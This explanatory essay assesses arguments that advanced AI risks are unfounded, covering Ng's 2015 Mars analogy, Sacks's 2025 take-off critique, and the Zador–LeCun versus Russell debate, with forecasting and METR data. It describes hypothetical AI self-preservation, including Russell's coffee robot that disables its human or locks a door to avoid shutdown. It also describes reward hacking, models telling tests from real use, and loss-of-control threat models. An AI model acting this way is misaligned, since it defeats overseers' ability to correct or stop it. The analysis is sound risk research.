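# Arguments that the risks of advanced AI are unfounded, and what complacency could cost

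## What the warnings say and what it takes to dismiss them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on their own have become ordinary products since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Some of the people who built the field have warned that more advanced systems could do harm on a very large scale. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Other scientists, investors and officials think the warnings are baseless, exaggerated or self-serving. The warnings are set out in books and scholarly papers, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that critics had made their case largely in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that hardly any academic work set it out systematically. Anyone who wants to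 test the sceptical arguments therefore has to reconstruct them first, starting with the warnings they respond to.

Much of the dispute involves two terms. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital services. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Swoboda and colleagues show that both sides use the words loosely, and the thresholds differ widely. SB 53 (2025), California's law on large AI developers, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which reserves "existential" for risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. *AI Survival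 Stories* (2026), by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but leaves out a future in which AI systems hold political power and let people run their private lives. A cyberattack could meet California's threshold and fall far short of the other two, so a good argument that AI won't cause extinction may not weaken the case for a law like SB 53.

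### Misuse and accident

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts the risks of advanced AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Warnings of catastrophe mostly concern malicious use and malfunctions.

The argument from misuse doesn't depend on any assumption about AI systems' goals. Lack of expert knowledge stops most people who might try to make a biological weapon. Language models can supply some of that knowledge, including laboratory instructions, and made-to-order DNA keeps getting cheaper. This brings such a weapon within reach of more people, including small groups and individuals. AI might also make the weapons more dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used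 a drug-design system to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from information to a working weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much of an obstacle those physical barriers still are. Several developers nevertheless added safeguards to new models in 2025, because they could not rule out from their own tests that the models would give novices meaningful help. The same concern applies to computer security, with fewer physical barriers, because a program that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

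AI agents can cause harm by accident, without any attacker. Because an agent acts without step-by-step approval, people have less chance to intervene before a mistake does damage, and the damage grows with what the agent has permission to access.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini break the case into four questions: why an AI system would seek power, why it would succeed, why that would be a catastrophe, and why anyone would build such a system.

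The argument for expecting power-seeking begins with misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, they reward good results and let training adjust the system, which can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward may not match what the developers want. In a boat-racing game, a system rewarded for points steered in circles to collect more of them instead of winning. Second, the reward may be sound but produce a habit that fails in new settings. One system learned to pick up shields against monsters and kept picking them up in worlds without monsters.

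Neither system harmed anyone. The argument that such mistakes could become dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them if it has money for computers, and none if someone switches it off. A system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even without malice or a survival instinct. The orthogonality thesis is the related claim that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so intelligence alone would not give a system decent goals.

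The best-known explanation for why such a system would succeed is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Swoboda and colleagues' version includes I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a system that improves itself gets better at improving itself. Bales and colleagues describe two routes to power that don't require superintelligence, so refuting the intelligence explosion would not rule them out. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems that fall short of superintelligence could become very numerous and cooperate. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as when an army gives AI control of its drones.

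Catastrophe would then come from conflict, because a powerful system with other aims has reason to disable people who might interfere and to take resources they depend on. People might build such a system anyway because they are racing a rival, do not believe in the danger, or saw it behave well in testing, before its behavior changed.

Each step in this reasoning has critics, and Bales and colleagues collect their objections. Gallow concluded that some of the supposed sub-goals are plausibly convergent and others are not. Salib argued that a system might avoid self-improvement because it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals. Goertzel pointed out that safety depends on the goals real systems end up with after human design and training, which need not resemble goals in general. Drexler held that people can build advanced systems with no goals of the relevant kind. Müller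 and Cannon argued that an intelligence general enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its aims and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened multitudes without such reflection. Grace (2022), who works in the field, also listed holes in the case for AI risk in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, addressing an argument that starts from the claim that any superhuman system will probably be goal-directed.

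Estimates of the danger range from Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI to probabilities too small to guide policy. Bales and colleagues read the arguments as attempts to show that the danger is plausible rather than to prove it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, using evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They added that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

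### Four different conclusions

Someone who rejects these warnings may mean that the danger is impossible, unlikely, or not yet worth acting on, or that the people warning of it don't deserve trust. These are separate conclusions, and evidence for one may not support another.

An argument that the harms are impossible has to identify a barrier that no amount of money or ingenuity could overcome. Candidates include limits on computation and the idea that only living brains can think. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) replies that computational limits offer no comfort if they lie above the human level. A barrier to superintelligence would also not reduce the risk of people misusing AI. But an impossibility argument that ruled out every route to harm would justify doing nothing, which none of the other three conclusions can do alone.

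To call the danger unlikely is to make a claim about probability. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, has said that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of if-then steps, and that a failure at any point would cancel the apocalypse. Cappelen and colleagues use the same structure to reach a less comfortable result. They start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Then they look for ways in which one of the premises could fail. Science might hit a wall, humanity might ban the research, the systems' goals might keep them harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Any one of these is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail:

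P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

Here each f is the chance that a safeguard fails, given that the ones before it have already failed. If every safeguard has an even chance of holding, the product is one in sixteen, or about 6%. To reduce it to one in ten thousand, each safeguard must have a 90% chance of holding. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk demands unreasonable confidence. A reader who finds a scientific barrier very likely will disagree, and the formula cannot settle that disagreement, but it does show that it must be about the values of f.

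A person can think the danger is fairly probable and still hold that action should wait. That position depends on how soon the danger could arrive, how long a safeguard takes to work once someone decides to build it, and whether early effort would be wasted. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Similarly, the argument that distant risks distract from present harms is about priorities, and it could be true even if the danger is real.

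Evidence about the funding, career interests and past predictions of people who warn about AI may be a good reason to give their word less weight, but it does not affect whether their premises are true. Distrust can also apply to people who dismiss the warnings. Yampolskiy lists conflict of interest among the causes of scepticism and compares the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies.

### Sorting the sceptics

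Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, sorts about three dozen objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical heading alone has thirteen, from the claim that superintelligence is impossible to the claim that we could simply turn the machine off. Using definitions from the debate over climate change, Yampolskiy describes AI risk denial as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. Yampolskiy applies this label to people who see no risk in existing systems, but accepts doubt about future superintelligence as scepticism, since nobody can yet test such a system. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and arrange the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", with headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "Something Else Takes Priority".

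Both schemes assume what they have to show. The consensus that Yampolskiy invokes is mainly that of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they already think the risk is serious. Yampolskiy disputes the objection that most AI researchers are not worried, then adds that majorities do not decide scientific facts, a principle that also weakens the appeal to consensus. Classifying sceptical arguments by their errors leaves no room for one that is correct. Many of the replies may be right, but a reader has to check each one because the labels don't show which are.

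The related charge that sceptics have not read the literature has some support. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. But 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many experts who did not know the term still thought the risks warranted concern.

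*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, sorts positions by where they depart from the usual argument for AI risk. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence is not coming. "How-skeptics" think it could not take over, "why-skeptics" that it would not want to, "solvabilists" that a solution will arrive in time, and "anthropociders" that humanity's replacement would be a good thing. This is fairer, though the fizzler group combines three different claims: that superintelligence is impossible, that it is far off, and that the people who warn about it have ulterior motives. The author also notes that partial positions combine, so someone who thinks the danger is somewhat distant and somewhat solvable may not worry much about it. In a British poll that the post cites, 61% of the people who put the existential risk from AI below 1% said this was because something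 else would destroy civilisation first.

Cappelen and colleagues also sort by premise, and they acknowledge that their framing puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how humanity survives. Yampolskiy puts the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe. Neither adds evidence, because a burden of proof only determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Where to place it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

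### Where the two sides part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a December 2025 study revised in September 2026, used language models to reconstruct arguments about AI's risks and effects from the Lex Fridman Podcast. The study covered this series of long interviews, which has featured many leading figures in AI, from its start in April 2018 to March 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted every conclusion with its premises and labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. At each step, two models worked separately, and a third compared their output with the source and produced the final version.

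The models found 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. Of those 209, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Across all topics, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left about a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgements unstated.

Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on existential risk, leaving out pairs from the same speaker, and had the models ask whether one person could hold both. In 7,526 of 9,182 pairs the answer was no. For those pairs the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning clashes that do not depend on some other clash. If all premises were equally contentious, each type's share of the roots would match its share of the premises. It did not:

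| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and why. Forecasts caused more than twice as much disagreement as one would expect from their number, and facts about half as much. A typical pessimist expected a misaligned superintelligence to pursue goals with no place for humans, while many optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

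One podcast is a narrow sample. A single host chooses the guests and the questions, and Koçak and colleagues note that the programme leans towards scientific and technical argument. Legislators, investors and campaigners do much of their arguing elsewhere, so the figures don't measure how common each argument is in public debate. The researchers also tuned their instructions to this same material. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later sorting of disagreements. The unstated premises are reconstructions that assume each speaker meant to be coherent. Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project that gives their findings some support. In it, opposing experts argued for months, changed their views little, and also differed more over forecasts and causes than over morals.

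The study's main finding is useful to anyone who wants to judge who is right, though the study itself does not. Forecasts can be checked once their dates pass, and researchers can test many causal claims, so readers can now partly check a dismissal from 2015 or 2023 against the evidence. Three questions help with assessing a particular dismissal. What are the argument's premises, including the unstated ones? What evidence bears on each premise, including evidence that has appeared since the argument was made? If the argument is wrong, who would be harmed, how badly, and would there still be time to build a safeguard?

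## Andrew Ng in 2015 and the argument that the danger is too far off

In February 2015 Andrew Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and had previously taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning that AI might wipe out the human race, and a reporter for the news site Fusion asked Ng about the danger. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in a few hundred years, he said, and pollution there might then kill some of them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The interview is still online at Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, and the robotics site Robohub (2015) posted the opening under the same title on 27 February.

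Ng kept using the comparison, and some versions were more dismissive than others. A personal blog post, *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), quotes another version from 2015, in which Ng granted that there "could be a race of killer robots in the far future". In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, originally a Quora answer, Ng added that we "haven't even landed on the planet yet". Fortune (2016) reported that Ng, speaking at a conference in March 2016, did not want to sit on a committee on the subject but said other people were welcome to start them. By 2017, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017), Ng was saying that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years.

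Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. AI that could endanger humanity is very far off, perhaps by centuries.
2. Nobody can do useful work now on a problem that far off.
3. So effort spent on it today is wasted.

Ng supported the first premise with an example from machine translation. English-to-Chinese systems had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than any person could read, yet they still translated worse than people did. Ng concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". That was a reasonable view of the technology in 2015, but it didn't show how long those ideas would take to find. When the reporter asked about sentient AI in 40 years, Ng gave no date. Later in the interview Ng guessed at hundreds or thousands of years but added "I don't know", which leaves the date unknown rather than distant. Ng was also talking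 about machines that become sentient and turn evil, but the warnings about misuse and misalignment don't depend on either.

Ng's conclusion depends just as much on the second premise, that early work on this particular problem would achieve nothing. Distance alone doesn't make early effort pointless. Retirement is about forty years away for most people of 25, and saving for it early is still sensible because the money needs time to grow. But early work on some problems is useless. Someone in 1815 who worried about collisions between aircraft, for example, could have done nothing to prevent them.

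The Mars comparison also depends on the unstated assumption that dangerous AI would give people as much notice as overpopulation on Mars would. A settlement on Mars would fill up over generations, and the settlers could count themselves, so they would have decades of notice. With similar notice of dangerous AI, waiting would be safe. But if AI could go from harmless to dangerous faster than people could build protection, they would have to start before the danger was visible, however far off it was.

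### How the forecasts turned out

Unlike a forecast of several hundred years, short-term forecasts can be checked within our lifetimes, and in October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

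Several of these forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. One of Todd's own forecasts was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult math problems with known answers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
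| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel, but even he had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach the high nineties until 2030. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google,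 was one of the few who predicted the advance in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, rose just as steeply. Phan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. That model had access to tools, so the comparison slightly favors it.

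Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. The first is that AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index of capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. The second is that benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so forecasters can see a small early gain and fail to expect a large later one.

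Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, depicted AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked its early predictions against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers twelve well-known predictions. Five had been settled by August 2026, and four of those had failed. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, and Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so it probably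 overstates how often people expect too much. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has an interest in concluding that events moved faster than sceptics thought.

The bold forecasts that Todd and the *AI 2027* team graded were early by months or perhaps a couple of years, although Hinton's forecast about radiologists has missed by more. The researchers' median forecast for mathematics was wrong by 28 years. No AI has turned evil in Ng's sense, so his first premise has not been refuted. But specialists were wrong by decades about when a well-defined achievement would come, which gives little reason to trust anyone who puts a vaguer one centuries away. Ng was probably right in 2015 that human-level AI needed new ideas, but researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years later, in 2017.

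### How long a safeguard takes

Preparation time is how long a safeguard takes from the decision to build it until it works. It offers a way to test the second premise with numbers. Suppose that some AI capability doubles every 6 months and that a safeguard takes 24 months to build. Four doublings fit into 24 months, so the capability will have grown 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16-fold before the safeguard works. In general:

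growth during preparation = 2^(preparation time ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time of 6 months is an illustration, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured a real one. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, puts the trend from 2019 to 2025 at a little under two doublings a year, close to the illustration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster recent doubling time of four months. At that rate, the capability doubles six times in 24 months and grows 64-fold.

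| Preparation time | Growth if capability doubles every 6 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 16-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 months | 64-fold | 512-fold |

In January 2026 the leading model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. If horizons kept doubling every four months, a safeguard that was begun that month and took 24 months to develop would start working when models could handle tasks of 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Cotra's experience suggests this extrapolation is plausible. On 14 January Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra now expected more than 100 by December.

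The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would put the 24-month figure anywhere between about 44 and 102. The individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two, and METR's own range for the 12-hour model was 5 to 66 hours.

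A 64-fold increase in task length also doesn't make a system 64 times as capable, let alone 64 times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This unevenness lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes. Beyond that range, multiplying the human time by a given factor made tasks harder for AI by a fairly steady amount, so the objection is weaker for current models, which passed 30 minutes some time ago.

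The survey of researchers shows how a bad forecast can lead people to start a long preparation too late. If someone in December 2024 had wanted a safeguard in place before AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem, and the safeguard took 24 months to build, they could have waited until 2052 to start, going by the median estimate of 2054. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey, so even a safeguard started on the day of the survey would have been three months late. Solving a mathematics problem harms nobody, and a dangerous ability might arrive more slowly. But anyone deciding when to start has to consider the earliest plausible date as well as the most likely one.

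Ng could accept all this and still say that early work is useless because nobody knows what to build. This is the stronger part of his argument, and rapid progress supports it, since a safeguard designed for this year's models may not suit those of two years later. For example, by March 2026 models could complete nearly all of METR's software tasks, and in November METR published a harder set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

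The objection works against some kinds of preparation but not others. Nobody in 2015 could have written a detailed procedure for supervising the AI agents of 2026, but people could have worked on measuring what AI systems can do, securing the computers that run essential services, or setting up ways to report accidents. None of this depends much on how the systems work inside. The claim that nothing useful can be done early would have to be true of all these examples, and Ng's 2016 remark about committees suggests that he didn't hold it so strictly.

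### David Sacks and the take-off that had not come

Ten years after Ng's interview, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, made a newer version of the argument in a post, claiming that the danger should have appeared by now and had not. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) dates the post to 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. He said they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon reach "a godlike superintelligence". Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were specialising. He added that AI still could not set its own objectives and that people had to prompt it and check its output. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted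 the post under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

This was a largely accurate description of August 2025, and Sacks hedged it by saying "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." It was weaker as a refutation. Sacks named no particular forecast, and the best-known one at the time, *AI 2027*, had put its take-off in 2027, so it could not yet have failed. Close competition doesn't rule out a take-off, because several companies could speed up together. The warnings about misuse, or about large numbers of AI systems that fall short of superintelligence, never depended on one model pulling ahead.

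Outsiders can see little of whether AI has started to speed up its own development, because that work happens inside the companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, addressed the question in its safety report for a new model. The report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, while humans remain involved. This was good evidence for Sacks, more than a year later.

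On 29 November the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict it. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. He meant that AI systems help researchers design, train and debug the next models, which is more modest than what the term usually suggests, a loop in which each AI builds a better one. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the loop runs on its own.

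The two statements may both be true. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time in a research project and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole project still needs 82% of its former time, because the other four-fifths have not changed. An engineer would notice the difference every day, but a measurement of the entire process might show little improvement. The interview also came several weeks after the report, and a chief executive promoting new products has reason to stress how fast the company is moving. Nothing published so far shows which explanation matters most.

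METR found more acceleration at Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also discloses that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain how to interpret that evidence. If the estimate is roughly right, Sacks's picture of steady engineering progress was already out of date at one leading company 14 months after the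 post, though a doubling of speed is still far from a runaway process that ends in superintelligence.

### Fast progress is not the same as danger

The record since 2015 is strong evidence against the claim that powerful AI is comfortably far away, but weaker evidence that powerful AI is dangerous. A system can get much better at mathematics without becoming more able or more inclined to harm people. Evidence of that ability or inclination has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of what a model can contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or observations of how it behaves without supervision. Google's safety report assesses biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control separately from one another and from the speed of research.

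The progress has also been uneven. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's update in November 2026 included some work of this kind. Newsroom America reported that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a good research direction takes similar judgement, so this weakness may limit both how far AI can speed up its own development and the kind of take-off that Sacks had in mind.

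Most forecasters, Todd included, also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This fits the view that effects on society lag behind capability. The lag may not apply to every harm, though, because an attacker only has to learn to use a new technology and doesn't have to wait the years it takes an economy to reorganise around it.

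## Zador and LeCun in 2019 and the argument that machines will not seek control

A very capable AI system would pose little threat of its own accord if it had no interest in control. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in 2019 that machines would have no such interest. They asked why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answered, "It wouldn't." Their article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, appeared in Scientific American on 26 September.

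People expect otherwise, they wrote, because intelligence and dominance went together in our own past. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and that helped them reproduce. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and the goals themselves came from natural selection. In steps:

1. The drive to survive and dominate comes from natural selection rather than from intelligence.
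2. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
3. So they will lack the drive unless people build it in.
4. A system without the drive has no reason to seek control over people.

Zador and LeCun never stated the fourth step, but they need it to conclude that an accidental takeover is unlikely.

Their evidence for the first step came from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. In both species, the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun inferred that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Examples from a few species can't establish that, but people who warn about AI mostly accept the first step anyway. The orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

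The second step is true, but it is less reassuring now than it was in 2019. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by humans, who did evolve, and that text is full of people who bargain, threaten and cling to power. A model can reproduce that behaviour without having the instinct behind it.

In their article, Zador and LeCun expected armies to use AI as a weapon and many workers to lose their jobs, and they called both more worrying than a robot takeover. They thought that even if superintelligent robots fought a third world war, they would do so under human command.

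### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the article on Facebook. In the comments, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued against the fourth step, and Zador and Yoshua Bengio joined the debate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

Russell gave a small example of instrumental convergence using a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the agent any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

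Let the value of delivering the coffee be 1, and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off first.

expected reward if the robot leaves the human alone = 1 − p

expected reward if the robot presses the button = 1

Pressing the button is better whenever p, the chance of being switched off, is above zero, even if it is one in a million. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. His reply also works in the toy world. If the designers subtract a penalty c for harming a person, pressing the button earns 1 − c and is better only when c is smaller than p. With a 1% chance of being switched off and a penalty worth ten coffees, the robot leaves the human alone.

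So Russell was right that a machine can have a reason to disable people without a drive to dominate, and the fourth step fails. LeCun was also right that one extra term removes this particular behaviour, but a robot may have other options. If it could lock the kitchen door to keep the human from reaching the switch, and the designers didn't think to penalise that, locking the door would earn the full reward of 1.

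Zador argued that killing people would be a poor plan for a robot because survivors would retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could choose gentler methods, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wanted to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah, added that there are too many exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

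LeCun also argued that a robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that people can add new terms to the objective when problems appear. He said that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a person without being clever. He also claimed that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

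The point about delivery holds for an errand, but not for a job that never ends, such as running a company's computer network. The claim about specialised machines was the boldest, and LeCun offered no evidence for it in the thread. A defender has to protect every route because an attacker needs only one. Bengio also worried that defensive robots would carry weapons and could themselves have the wrong objectives. LeCun compared these robots to a police force with authority only over other AI systems.

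The two sides also argued about a real case, Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because LeCun had said that nobody competent would give a powerful system a bad objective, yet his own employer had done so with a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since the company had noticed bad effects and corrected them. The example supports Russell's view that capable people can easily choose a bad objective, and LeCun's view that they can fix it. But Facebook's system had no way to resist the fix, so the case doesn't show what would happen with a system that could.

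By the end, the disagreement was narrower than the article had made it look. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every effect of an objective and that people must be able to change it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and that Russell was not. If failure would kill all eight billion people, the remaining 0.1% amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a person could share LeCun's optimism and still want a lot of safety research.

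A reviewer later wrote on the blog turntrout that both sides made good points but that the debate was confused. The reviewer thought they should have argued about how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for the goals a real system might have, or that training teaches a system to seek power. Russell's toy world shows that this can happen, but not how often.

### LeCun's later reasoning

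LeCun's case had changed by the time he appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. In their study of the podcast, Koçak and colleagues broke his reasoning on catastrophic risk into 15 premises. Only one restates the 2019 argument that social species have a built-in desire to dominate and that people have no significant incentive to build that desire into AI, because they want machines that obey. Most of the others are about how people would keep control if something went wrong.

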